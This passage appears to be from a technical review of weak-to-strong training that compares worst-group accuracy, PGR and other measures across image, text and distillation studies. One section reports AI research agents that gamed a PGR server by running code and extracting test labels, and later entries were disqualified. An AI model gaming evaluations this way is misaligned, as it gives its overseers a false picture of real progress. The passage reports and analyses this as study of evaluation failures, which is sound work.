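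In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the supervisor on either balanced data or data with the original skew. They then varied the minority's share of the unlabelled pool while keeping the pool the same size. Their theory predicts that the weak-to-strong gain shrinks as the minority's share of the pool moves further from its share of the supervisor's training data. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the predicted direction as the pool became more balanced.

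| Data set | Balanced supervisor, average gain rose | Balanced supervisor, worst-group gain rose | Skewed supervisor, average gain fell | Skewed supervisor, worst-group gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

The supervisor stays the same while the pool changes, so any change in the gain comes from the student's accuracy. With a skewed supervisor, a more balanced pool usually made the student worse, even on its worst group. When the pool also had the original skew, the gain averaged over all pairs was positive on every data set.

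A simpler explanation than the distance between the two minority shares is that a skewed supervisor mislabels more of a balanced pool. Suppose the supervisor is 95% accurate where the cue is right and 60% accurate where it misleads. It would mislabel about 7% of a pool with a 5% minority, but 22.5% of a balanced pool. Most of the additional errors would follow the cue, which makes them easy to learn. A balanced supervisor is likely to be about equally accurate on both kinds of image, so balancing its pool weakens the cue without adding many wrong labels. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the one in the theory, where the pseudolabels are correct on average.

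The results for skewed supervisors are also less certain than those for balanced ones. If the pairs were independent and each change were equally likely to go either way, seven or more of the ten would go the predicted way about 17% of the time. The ten pairs are made from only five networks, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Chance is a less likely explanation because the results agree across data sets, but the same five networks appear in all of them.

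### Why the two measures mostly agree

On the three data sets with groups, the prediction held for 29 of 30 pairs under either measure when the supervisor was balanced. With a skewed supervisor, it held for 23 pairs under average accuracy and 22 under worst-group accuracy.

The two measures can have similar totals and still disagree about particular pairs. In the balanced case, they disagree on two pairs, one on BFFHQ and one on BG-COCO. In the skewed case, the totals show only that they disagree on between three and 15 pairs.

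The totals are similar partly because the "average accuracy" here is a balanced average, in which the two minority groups together have half the weight. A large change in worst-group accuracy will therefore usually change this average too.

A natural average could lead to the opposite conclusion from a balanced one. Suppose a change to the Waterbirds pool lowers the student's accuracy by 10 points on each minority group and raises it by 1 point on each majority group. The balanced average falls by 4.5 points, but the natural average rises by about 0.45 points if the minority groups together make up 5% of the data. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on how often a natural average would hide a loss in the worst group.

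They don't settle the matter for PGR either, because Liu and colleagues report gains in accuracy. A ceiling model trained on the same pool with correct labels would probably also improve as the pool became more balanced, so a student with a balanced supervisor could become more accurate while recovering a smaller fraction of the gap.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to improve the student when the supervisor's data and the pool have different minority shares. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, the student makes a prediction for every image in the pool. The method keeps the fraction of images on which the student is most confident, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities (lower entropy means more confidence). The student then trains again on this subset, still using the supervisor's pseudolabels but with a loss that is less affected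 by wrong labels.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the pseudolabel. It becomes very large when the student firmly rejects the pseudolabel, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. The replacement is generalised cross-entropy:

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, an example's influence on training is $p^q$ times what it would be under cross-entropy. If $q$ is 0.7 and the student gives a pseudolabel a 1% probability, that example has about 4% of its usual influence. At a 90% probability, it keeps about 93%.

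With a skewed supervisor and a balanced pool, the examples the student was most confident about were almost all from the majority, and both models nearly always labelled them correctly. The method therefore helps the minority by discarding most minority images, which makes sense if their pseudolabels are often wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to the lower minority share in the new training set, but selection also removes wrong labels, and either effect could raise accuracy.

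The experiments tested the method with every combination of skewed and balanced training sets. The figures below are mean relative improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy counts as a 10% improvement.

| Data set | Supervisor's data | Pool | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Balanced | Skewed | 6.32% | 10.12% |
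| Waterbirds | Skewed | Balanced | 7.72% | 32.15% |
| BFFHQ | Balanced | Skewed | 5.52% | 4.06% |
| BFFHQ | Skewed | Balanced | 3.12% | 3.57% |
| BG-COCO | Balanced | Skewed | 10.51% | 11.76% |
| BG-COCO | Skewed | Balanced | 4.50% | 3.71% |
| ImageNet-9 | Balanced | Skewed | 12.23% | – |
| ImageNet-9 | Skewed | Balanced | 11.23% | – |

The same gain in percentage points is a larger relative improvement when the starting accuracy is low. If worst-group accuracy started at 40% and average accuracy at 80%, the 32.15% and 7.72% would mean gains of about 13 and 6 points, although the first percentage is more than four times the second. Averaging relative improvements over pairs can also exaggerate the gain. If one pair's student goes from 20% to 40% and another's stays at 80%, the mean relative improvement is 50%, although mean accuracy rises only from 50% to 60%.

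In two rows, average accuracy improved by a larger percentage than worst-group accuracy did. A model's worst-group accuracy can't exceed its balanced average, so for any single pair, a smaller percentage gain on the worst group is also a smaller gain in points. Therefore, on BG-COCO with a skewed supervisor, the method seems to have helped the other groups more than the worst one.

The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 cases, where a case is one pair of networks on one data set in one setting. All three failures had a skewed supervisor and a balanced pool, and one of the two networks in each was MAE. For worst-group accuracy, Liu and colleagues report means over the pairs, so readers can't tell how many pairs improved.

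In ablations on Waterbirds with a skewed supervisor, retraining on the whole pool instead of the confident subset lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.58 points and average accuracy by 4.84. Replacing the method's loss with cross-entropy lowered them by only 2.39 and 1.00 points. With a balanced supervisor, the loss mattered slightly more than selecting the confident subset.

### A comparison that depends on the measure

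The clearest case in which the choice of measure changes the conclusion comes from a comparison between retraining and the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tried both methods on Waterbirds and reported the difference between their mean relative improvements. Subtracting this from the results for retraining gives the results for the confidence loss:

| Supervisor's data | Measure | Retraining | Confidence loss |
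|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | Average accuracy | 7.72% | 1.82% |
| Skewed | Worst-group accuracy | 32.15% | 28.74% |
| Balanced | Average accuracy | 6.32% | 1.10% |
| Balanced | Worst-group accuracy | 10.12% | 6.24% |

With a skewed supervisor, retraining improves average accuracy more than four times as much as the confidence loss does, but their gains in worst-group accuracy are close. Someone who saw only the averages could reasonably conclude that the confidence loss does almost nothing about the spurious cue, even though it gives the worst group most of the benefit that retraining does.

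When worst-group accuracy improves a lot but average accuracy improves only a little, other groups may have lost accuracy. In the example with starting points of 40% and 80%, the confidence loss would raise worst-group accuracy by 11.5 points, which alone would add 2.9 points to the balanced average. The average would rise by only 1.5 points, so the other groups would have to lose some accuracy.

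Liu and colleagues also tried more settings for retraining, with up to 14 combinations of subset size and $q$, compared with four strengths of the confidence loss. Choosing settings on validation images from the balanced test set requires correct labels and an even mix of groups, although the retraining step itself requires neither.

### Toxic comments and other text

All these experiments use images. The semi-supervised experiments of Zhu and colleagues, whose benefit ratio is the older equivalent of group PGR, provide some evidence for text. One of their data sets, Jigsaw, consists of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and records which identities each comment mentions. They divided the comments into eight groups by combining four racial identities with the two labels.

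| Training data | Groups with a negative ratio | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 3 | −13.8% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| 400 labels, labelled data balanced | 2 | −11.3% | 33.9% | 13.0% |
| 400 labels, all data balanced | 1 | −7.4% | 40.6% | 13.7% |
| 800 labels, all data balanced | 0 | 3.9% | 25.0% | 15.1% |

The unweighted mean of the eight ratios rises by less than 3 percentage points from the first row to the last, while the lowest ratio rises by almost 18. A researcher who looked only at the mean would have seen little reason to balance the data or collect more labels.

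These results are compatible with the finding that a balanced pool can hurt, because Zhu and colleagues didn't test a balanced pool with skewed labels, the combination that hurt Liu and colleagues' students. They balanced the labelled data first and the unlabelled data afterwards, so their last two rows have the same mix in both.

The ratios for individual groups are probably noisy. Non-toxic comments that mention white people had the highest ratio of any group in the first row and the lowest in the third. That lowest ratio, −7.41%, equals −2/27, and several others also equal fractions with small denominators. The recoverable gaps may have been so small that a few comments could change the sign of a ratio. The overall trend in the table is more convincing than any one group's result.

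Groups also benefited unequally when they were equally common. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, Zhu and colleagues used equal numbers of examples from each topic. Topics with higher accuracy before semi-supervised training still tended to have higher benefit ratios. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs, where they trained models to recognise 20 broad categories and tested them separately on the 100 narrower classes within those categories. Some narrower classes had negative ratios, although the training labels gave only the broad categories.

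### Losses in distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student usually learns from the predictions of a teacher at least as large as itself, which is the reverse of weak-to-strong training. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) asked whether distillation benefits every group. They treated each class as a group in most of their experiments, and compared the distilled student with the same network trained directly on correct labels. That network corresponds to the student's ceiling in weak-to-strong training, rather than to its supervisor.

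The ImageNet experiments covered six combinations of teacher and student from the ResNet family. Distillation raised average accuracy in four of them, by 0.15 to 0.42 points. Accuracy averaged over the ten worst classes fell in all six, by 0.43 to 3.80 points. When teacher and student were both ResNet-34, average accuracy rose by 0.42 points, while accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 2.60 points.

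On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two smaller image benchmarks, however, distillation improved both average and worst-class accuracy. When the researchers made some CIFAR-100 classes much rarer than others, distillation still raised average accuracy by 2.17 points but lowered worst-class accuracy by 1.46. After the same change to CIFAR-10, distillation raised worst-class accuracy by 4.40 points. Rare classes can evidently still benefit if a few examples are enough to learn them.

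Once the worst group's accuracy is 0%, worst-group accuracy can't show further harm to other groups. On a version of ImageNet with rare classes, the worst class had 0% accuracy with and without distillation, but the average accuracy over the 100 worst classes fell by 0.32 points with distillation.

Lukasik and colleagues traced the losses to confident mistakes by the teacher. They sorted the classes of the skewed CIFAR-100 into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy and calculated the teacher's margin, which is the probability it gives to the right class minus its highest probability for any wrong class. In the five sets where the average margin was negative, the student was generally less accurate than the teacher, so it added errors to those it copied. This finding is the closest to a weak-to-strong result because it compares the student with its teacher.

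Distillation can also lower accuracy for groups defined by personal attributes. On census data, distillation between random forests (models that combine many decision trees) raised average accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered accuracy by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women. According to Liu and colleagues, later work by Vilouras, Wang, Kenfack and their co-authors, and by Lee and Lee, also found that distillation from a strong teacher to a weaker student can harm minority groups.

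A weak-to-strong student, with more capacity than its supervisor, might avoid some of this harm. But limited capacity can't fully explain the harm, because it also appeared when teacher and student were the same size. Lukasik and colleagues' students could also learn from the correct labels as well as the teacher's predictions, a safeguard that plain weak-to-strong training lacks. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that common remedies, such as filtering by confidence or combining several teachers, still train the student to imitate the teacher.

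### Labels from simple rules

Other researchers use a statistical model to combine weak labels from several rough sources, such as hand-written rules, into one pseudolabel. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that uses a credit-score threshold to judge loan applications. The rule may work well for people born in the country and badly for immigrants, who have had less time to build up a score. Shin and colleagues prove that a rule's accuracy on one group can fall to that of random guessing even if a model trained on correct labels would be fair.

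The experiments report differences between groups but not each group's accuracy. One measure is the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of actual positives that a model identifies. On a bank-marketing data set, replacing correct labels with weak ones lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 67.4% and raised this gap from 11.7 to 45.0 points. On census data, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 71.7%, but the gap barely changed, from 33.1 to 32.5 points. The weak labels would seem harmless on the census data if the gap were the only measure.

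When a rule works badly for one group, Shin and colleagues reduce the bias by matching people in that group with similar people in the other group and using the labels the rule gives to those matches. On the bank data, a simple version of this method both raised accuracy to 87.6% and cut the gap to 6.4 points.

### Unfamiliar data

A supervisor may also have to label data unlike anything in its training set. Jeon and colleagues studied this with their 19 kinds of corrupted photographs and report that the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them.

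This count comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. The student's PGR was negative on 6 kinds of corruption with a standard pretrained supervisor and on 14 with supervisors whose final layer the researchers had retrained. One of the 14 is fog, but the student's listed accuracy there is 14.04%, higher than the supervisor's 13.92%, so the negative PGR is probably a misprint. If the accuracies are right, the combined count should be 10.

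Jeon and colleagues' own method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. It starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. In the version with retrained supervisors, the results were:

| Across the 19 corruptions | Supervisor | Plain student | RAVEN student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 17.5% | 17.3% | 18.3% |
| Lowest accuracy (impulse noise) | 4.0% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
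| Accuracy on frost | 10.5% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Accuracy on glass blur | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.3% |

RAVEN beat the supervisor on both mean accuracy and lowest accuracy, but did worse than the supervisor on frost and glass blur. Neither measure shows these two losses, but the lowest PGR does, at −5.8% for glass blur. Each corruption had its own student, but the same pattern could occur in a single model if the harmed group is not the one with the lowest accuracy.

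Jeon and colleagues also used photographs from new wildlife cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. Plain students gained 3.0 points on the wildlife photographs and 0.9 on the tissue slides. They lost 0.5 on the satellite images, well within the variation between runs. The average over the three data sets rose by 1.1 points. Each accuracy covers all the test images in a data set, so it could hide losses at particular cameras or hospitals.

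The language results need the same caution. The supervisor, a small Llama model, had 68.2% accuracy on Amazon product reviews by people whose reviews it had not seen. Its student, a larger Llama model, reached 68.6% with plain training and 71.1% with RAVEN, compared with a ceiling of 72.2%. RAVEN raised PGR from 11% to 75%, but these scores pool all the reviewers.

Other recent work also addresses weak labels on unfamiliar data. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal representations to judge which of its labels to trust, on the grounds that confident wrong labels can destabilise the student. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines biological data in which the relationship between the weak labels and the truth may itself change.

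## When the groups are unknown or the cue also works on the test set

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires a list of groups and test examples from each. Sagawa and colleagues had both because they constructed Waterbirds. With other data, the people training a model may not know which cue it has learned. Even if they do, their test set may contain few examples where the cue misleads.

In the extreme case, the test set contains no examples where the cue and the correct label disagree. If every waterbird in the test images had water behind it and every landbird had land, a student that looked at the birds and a student that looked at the backgrounds could give identical answers. No score computed from those answers, whether average accuracy, worst-group accuracy or PGR, could be used to distinguish the two students. Short of looking inside the models, the only remedy is to find or make test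 examples where the background doesn't match the bird, which requires someone to suspect the cue first.

### Shortcuts that passed an out-of-distribution test

Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran into this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), in which they had nine AI agents try to raise PGR. The agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. The agents submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

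The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The test set mixed examples from the same sources as the training data with examples from two other benchmarks. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were also using the test set to choose between methods. The 0.97 therefore probably overstates how well the best method would do on fresh data.

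The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method tested uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the supervisor's labels before training. Wen and colleagues think it failed because those preferences were too weak on the production data, possibly because of how the team elicited them. The summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but in the full study it had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

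The mathematics and coding tasks were to judge whether a proposed solution was correct, and the agents found shortcuts in both. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem is usually right. On coding, an agent worked out how to group solutions by the model that wrote them, and found which groups contained more correct solutions. Agents also gamed the score in other ways, such as running the code or extracting test labels from the server. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

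Both shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution tests, which used problems from the AIME competition for mathematics and problems harder than those in the training set for code. The most frequent answer was still usually right. An out-of-distribution test reveals reliance on a cue only if the cue stops working on that test.

Wen and colleagues did not predict what the agents would find, though they had taken care to remove cues. For instance, they balanced correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty so that a model could not predict the label from difficulty alone.

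An invented test set of 1,000 proposed answers shows which examples would have exposed the mathematics shortcut:

| | Most frequent answer to its problem | Less frequent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 50 |
| Wrong | 50 | 450 |

A student that accepts every popular answer and rejects every other one is 90% accurate. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 92%, this student's PGR is 0.91. A second student checks the mathematics and is 85% accurate in all four groups, but its PGR is only 0.68. The ranking reverses on the 100 answers that are either popular and wrong or unpopular and right, because the first student misjudges all of them and the second judges 85% correctly. For code, the corresponding examples are wrong solutions from a model that usually writes correct ones and correct solutions from a model that usually fails.

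The researchers had not thought of these groups, which are easy to build once someone has the idea. A program can count how often each answer occurs, and the researchers had sampled the code from the models themselves.

Popularity is evidence that an answer is correct. But the shortcut of choosing the most common answer uses neither the weak labels nor the strong model's ability, so a high PGR obtained this way isn't weak-to-strong success. The shortcut may also fail on problems too hard for the people checking them, which weak-to-strong experiments are meant to represent, because the most common answer could be a common mistake.

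### Accuracy where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong

One way to divide a test set without naming any cue is by whether the supervisor answered correctly. Let $a$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $r$ the student's accuracy on the examples the supervisor gets right, and $c$ its accuracy on the examples the supervisor gets wrong. Every example falls into exactly one part, so the student's overall accuracy is

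$$s = a\,r + (1-a)\,c$$

With a supervisor at 80%, two quite different students can both reach 86%:

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong | Overall | Mistakes corrected, per 100 examples | New mistakes, per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 100% | 30% | 86% | 6 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 10 | 4 |

The two students have the same PGR whatever the ceiling is. Assuming yes-or-no questions, Student 1 is right wherever the supervisor is right but copies 70% of its mistakes. Student 2 copies only half of those mistakes but gets some questions wrong that the supervisor got right. The supervisor is right four times as often as it is wrong, so losing one percentage point of accuracy on the questions it gets right cancels a gain of four points on the questions it gets wrong.

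A high $c$ alone doesn't show that a student has learned anything. On yes-or-no questions, a student that repeats the supervisor's answers but flips a random 10% of them would have an $r$ of 90% and a $c$ of 10%. $r$ and $c$ add up to 100% at any rate of random flipping. They add up to 130% for Student 1 and 145% for Student 2, so both can tell to some extent which of the supervisor's answers are wrong, and Student 2 is better at it.

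Unlike named groups, the split can reveal copying that nobody anticipated. For the background-only Waterbirds supervisor, $c$ would equal the student's accuracy on the pooled minority, and a researcher would get this number without having thought about backgrounds.

But the split can miss a failure that accuracy on a named group would show. In the earlier example with a 5% minority, the supervisor scored 90% on the majority and 40% on the minority, while the student scored 97% and 30%. Out of 10,000 examples, the supervisor gets 950 wrong in the majority and 300 in the minority. Suppose the student corrects 665 of the majority mistakes and adds none, but corrects none of the minority mistakes and adds 50. Then $r$ is 99.4% and $c$ is 53%. Both look good, although the student is less accurate than the supervisor on the minority.

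The split also doesn't help against the popular-answer shortcut. If the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to popularity, the student that follows popularity is 90% accurate on both parts and appears to correct nearly all the supervisor's errors. Low accuracy where the supervisor is wrong can reveal a cue that the student learned from its supervisor, but a cue that the student found elsewhere can raise this accuracy.

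### How many trusted labels the split needs

Dividing examples by whether the supervisor is right requires correct labels, just as group accuracy does. No amount of unlabelled data can replace them. Li and Cai prove this with two hypothetical worlds that have the same inputs, supervisor predictions and resulting students, and differ only in the unobserved true values. In the first world, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a mean squared error of 4.25, compared with the supervisor's 3.25. In the second, the student's error is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25. The student is therefore worse than its supervisor in one world and better in the other, and unlabelled data can't show which world is real.

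A limited number of clean labels can settle the question. For accuracy on yes-or-no questions, they are most useful on examples where the student and supervisor disagree, because the others contribute nothing to the gain. If the two disagree on a fraction $d$ of examples and the student is right on a fraction $q$ of those, its gain is $d(2q-1)$. Student 2 disagrees with its supervisor on 14% of examples and is right on 71% of them, so its gain is 6 points. With 200 clean labels on randomly chosen examples, the standard error of that gain would be about 2.6 points. With all 200 on disagreements from a large pool, it would be about 0.9. Labeling only disagreements is not enough to estimate $c$, which also requires finding examples that both models get wrong, and the models agree on those.

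Errors in the trusted labels affect $c$ more than they affect overall accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is really 95% accurate on yes-or-no questions and 1% of the test labels are wrong at random. About 16% of the supervisor's apparent mistakes would actually be correct answers, and a student that gave the same answers would seem to be copying mistakes.

### Knowledge that only one model has

The supervisor's mistakes include questions that the strong model could answer and questions that neither model can. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* distinguishes them by adding the ceiling to the split. For each model pair and task, the researchers sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the strong model trained on correct labels was right. The student's average accuracy was:

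| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling right | 97% | 71.9% |
| Ceiling wrong | 42.2% | 12% |

The student therefore corrected most of the mistakes that the ceiling avoided. The study's average accuracies also give the size of each cell. The supervisor was right on 79.2% of questions, the ceiling on 86.3%, and at least one of them on 89.2%, so the supervisor alone was wrong on 10.0% and both were wrong on 10.8%. Even a student that matched the ceiling on every question would have scored only 48% where the supervisor was wrong. The students scored roughly 40% there, which is fairly close to the ceiling's score, though far below 100%. So $c$ is easier to interpret with the ceiling's accuracy on the same examples beside it.

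The 42.2% is more surprising, because the strong model got those questions wrong even after training on correct labels. The researchers conclude that the student gained knowledge from its supervisor that the strong model lacked, which they call complementary knowledge. A student that combined all the knowledge in both models would reach 89.2%. If that figure replaces the usual ceiling, the average student's PGR falls from about 0.46 to 0.33.

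Some of the 42.2% may be due to chance. Fine-tuning the same model on a different random half of the training data changed about 11% of its predictions, which is how the researchers explain the 12% in the bottom-right cell. Such changes are probably more common on questions where the strong model is unsure, and it may be unsure about many of the questions that only the supervisor gets right. Training a second ceiling model on other correct labels would show how many of these questions the strong model gets right without the supervisor's help.

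When the same analysis was run on the student's own training questions, its accuracy was 56% where the ceiling was right and the weak supervisor was wrong, compared with 71.9% on new questions. The student had fitted many wrong pseudolabels but made that kind of mistake less often on new questions, so testing a student on its training questions would exaggerate how much it copies its supervisor.

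Dong and colleagues cite a strong negative correlation between similarity and gain. It was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Similarity means how much the two models' answers agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, and gain means how much weak-to-strong training raises the strong model's accuracy. Neither correlation shows that making two models less similar would cause a larger gain. The researchers who calculated the correlations also dropped several weak supervisors after finding that training on their labels made the student worse on some tasks, so the correlations describe cases where weak-to-strong training mostly worked.

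### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for mistakes that a student makes confidently while its supervisor is undecided. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", although the calculation uses only confidence and correctness, not any intention to deceive.

The test examples are pairs of chatbot responses, one of which people preferred. A model's confidence is a logistic function of the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that it assigns to the two responses. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means a strong preference for the response people chose, 0 a strong preference for the other, and 0.5 no preference. With the main threshold of 0.25, a blind-spot case is one where the student's confidence is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75.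 The score is the number of blind-spot cases divided by the student's total number of errors.

Osooli and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. They trained the supervisor either by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses or by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained the student by fine-tuning on the responses the supervisor preferred or by reinforcement learning from the supervisor's feedback. The scores on two sets of preference data about safe and harmless responses were:

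| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

The worst combination on one data set was not the worst on the other, so the supervisor's training seems to affect where the blind spots are. Across the eight settings, the rank correlation between the score and the variance of the student's confidence was 0.929, or 0.893 without the most extreme setting. The researchers suggest this variance as a possible early warning but describe the evidence as exploratory, since it comes from eight settings and one family of models. They haven't tested whether reducing the variance would reduce the errors.

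A larger problem is that the students' accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give. They made between 2,339 and 2,802 errors on 5,000 test pairs, so their accuracies were 44% to 53%. The scores therefore describe the mistakes of models that couldn't tell preferred responses from rejected ones on this test, and a student that had learned the task might make different mistakes. The scores are also divided by the number of errors, so a student could halve its score by making twice as many errors, as long as it made the additional ones with low confidence.

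The measure has a practical advantage over PGR because it needs only trusted labels and the two models' confidence, not a ceiling. An earlier "deception score" in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) required versions of both models trained on correct labels, to establish what each could get right.

However, the blind-spot score misses most errors that a student copies from a supervisor relying on a spurious cue. A supervisor that relies on the background will usually be confident that a pelican in a forest is a landbird, so a student that copies this mistake doesn't count as a blind-spot case. Osooli and colleagues also report a broader score that includes the supervisor's confident mistakes. On HH-RLHF, with reinforcement learning for both models, it was 0.300, compared with a blind-spot score of 0.073. The supervisor was therefore confidently wrong too in about three-quarters of the confident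 errors in the broader score.

### Searching for failing groups

None of these splits shows what the failing examples have in common. Methods for "slice discovery" are meant to identify this by searching for groups on which a model makes unusually many errors. A group usually counts as an error slice if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold, a definition that *GH-ESD* (2025) states formally.

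In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also wrongly answered that moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris means going south. The model may be treating a cold climate as a sign of a northern location, a spurious cue that few people would have listed in advance.

Most methods look for groups by clustering a model's internal representations of the examples. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. GEORGE clusters the examples within each class, and Spotlight looks for dense regions where the model's loss is high. Domino groups images with similar errors and then finds a text description for each group.

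The groups that clustering can find depend on the information it uses. *AIA²* (2026) uses both the content of each example and the model's predictions. Clustering on content alone ignores where the model fails, and clustering on predictions alone puts unrelated inputs together.

Konforti and colleagues designed a method to find groups whose cause people can understand. It works with a model that first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. The method takes the validation examples that the model got wrong, finds the concepts that most affect the final prediction, and clusters the examples by the model's scores for those concepts. Each group comes with a list of concepts that explain it. The method requires a model of this type and concept labels for its data, and its explanations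 can't include a cue that isn't among the concepts. Some groups reflect noise, so the researchers rank the groups by how consistent the wrong predictions are and how similar the examples are.

Another option is to have a person label some examples by group. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a program picked online comments and an annotator's label showed whether each belonged to a particular group. For groups such as comments that mention women or Christians, a few hundred labels were enough to classify the remaining comments with high accuracy. Groups defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad" or "disagree", were much harder to recognise, probably because their members share few words. The best result for "disagree" was 85.8% accuracy with 250 labelled comments out of about 12,500. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the group is, because answering "no" every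 time would give high accuracy for a rare group.

For data with unknown groups, Shin and colleagues combined slice discovery with their method for correcting biased weak labels. This gave the best published results on five of the ten data sets in a standard weak-supervision benchmark. The results suggest that the discovered groups were useful, but a better overall score doesn't show that they were the groups with the most serious failures.

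Sampling noise lowers measured worst-group accuracy, and the problem is worse in a search over many candidate groups. If a model's true error rate is 10% everywhere, about one in every 1,000 groups of 50 examples will have a measured error rate of 26% or more. A discovered group therefore needs checking on fresh examples. *GH-ESD* adds a test of whether errors become more frequent as examples fit the group's description more closely.

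In weak-to-strong training, a researcher could look for clusters among the mistakes the student shares with its supervisor, and separately among the mistakes only the student makes. A cluster of shared mistakes would suggest that the student copied a cue from the supervisor, while a cluster of new ones would suggest that it picked up a cue by itself. Both searches require trusted labels and a test set with some examples where the cue fails.

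One of the two shortcuts from the automated-researcher study would probably be easier to find than the other. Different models have different coding styles, so solutions by the same model may well cluster together, and the agents did group them this way. An answer's popularity, though, depends on the other answers to the same problem. A clustering method that processes one solution at a time has no direct information about popularity, so it could easily miss the popular wrong answers even if all of them were in the test set.

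## Which measure should decide success, and what to report

In the earlier example with a 5% minority, two students learned from a supervisor that is 90% accurate on the majority and 40% on the minority. The "lopsided" student reached 97% on the majority and 30% on the minority, and the "even" student reached 95% and 60%. The lopsided student has the higher average PGR, 0.64 against 0.60, but the even student has twice the worst-group accuracy. Which student is better depends on what counts as success.

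The argument for judging by the worst group can be put as follows:

Premise 1: The mix of cases in use may differ from the mix in the test set.

Premise 2: Good results on common cases do not make up for failures on rare ones.

Premise 3: The listed groups are the ones that matter.

Conclusion: A student should be judged by its accuracy on the worst of the listed groups.

Premises 1 and 2 are separate reasons to look beyond the average, and either could be enough. Premise 3 is needed in both cases.

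### A different mix of cases

If the minority stays at 5% of cases, the lopsided student is right slightly more often, 93.65% of the time against 93.25% for the other student. It loses this lead once the minority's share passes 6.25%. In a wildlife survey, moving a few cameras from lakes to woodland could easily change the mix by that much.

Worst-group accuracy protects against far larger changes. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) describes the usual aim of robust learning as doing well under the worst possible mixture of a fixed list of groups. One possible mixture consists entirely of minority cases, and hardly anyone expects to see it in practice. This is a reasonable objection to premise 1, because a guarantee against such an unlikely mixture may not justify losing much accuracy elsewhere.

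Evaluators can answer it by limiting how much the mix of cases may change. One result in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) assumes that no kind of case becomes more than *B* times as common as it was in the training data. With *B* = 2, a 5% minority could grow to at most 10%. At that share, the even student would be 91.5% accurate, the lopsided student 90.3% and the supervisor 85%.

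So a modest version of premise 1 is enough to favour the even student. The lopsided student still isn't a failure under that version, because it stays ahead of its supervisor until the minority reaches about 41% of cases. If the mix is known and stable, premise 1 doesn't apply, and the case for using worst-group accuracy depends on premise 2.

### Whether common successes make up for rare failures

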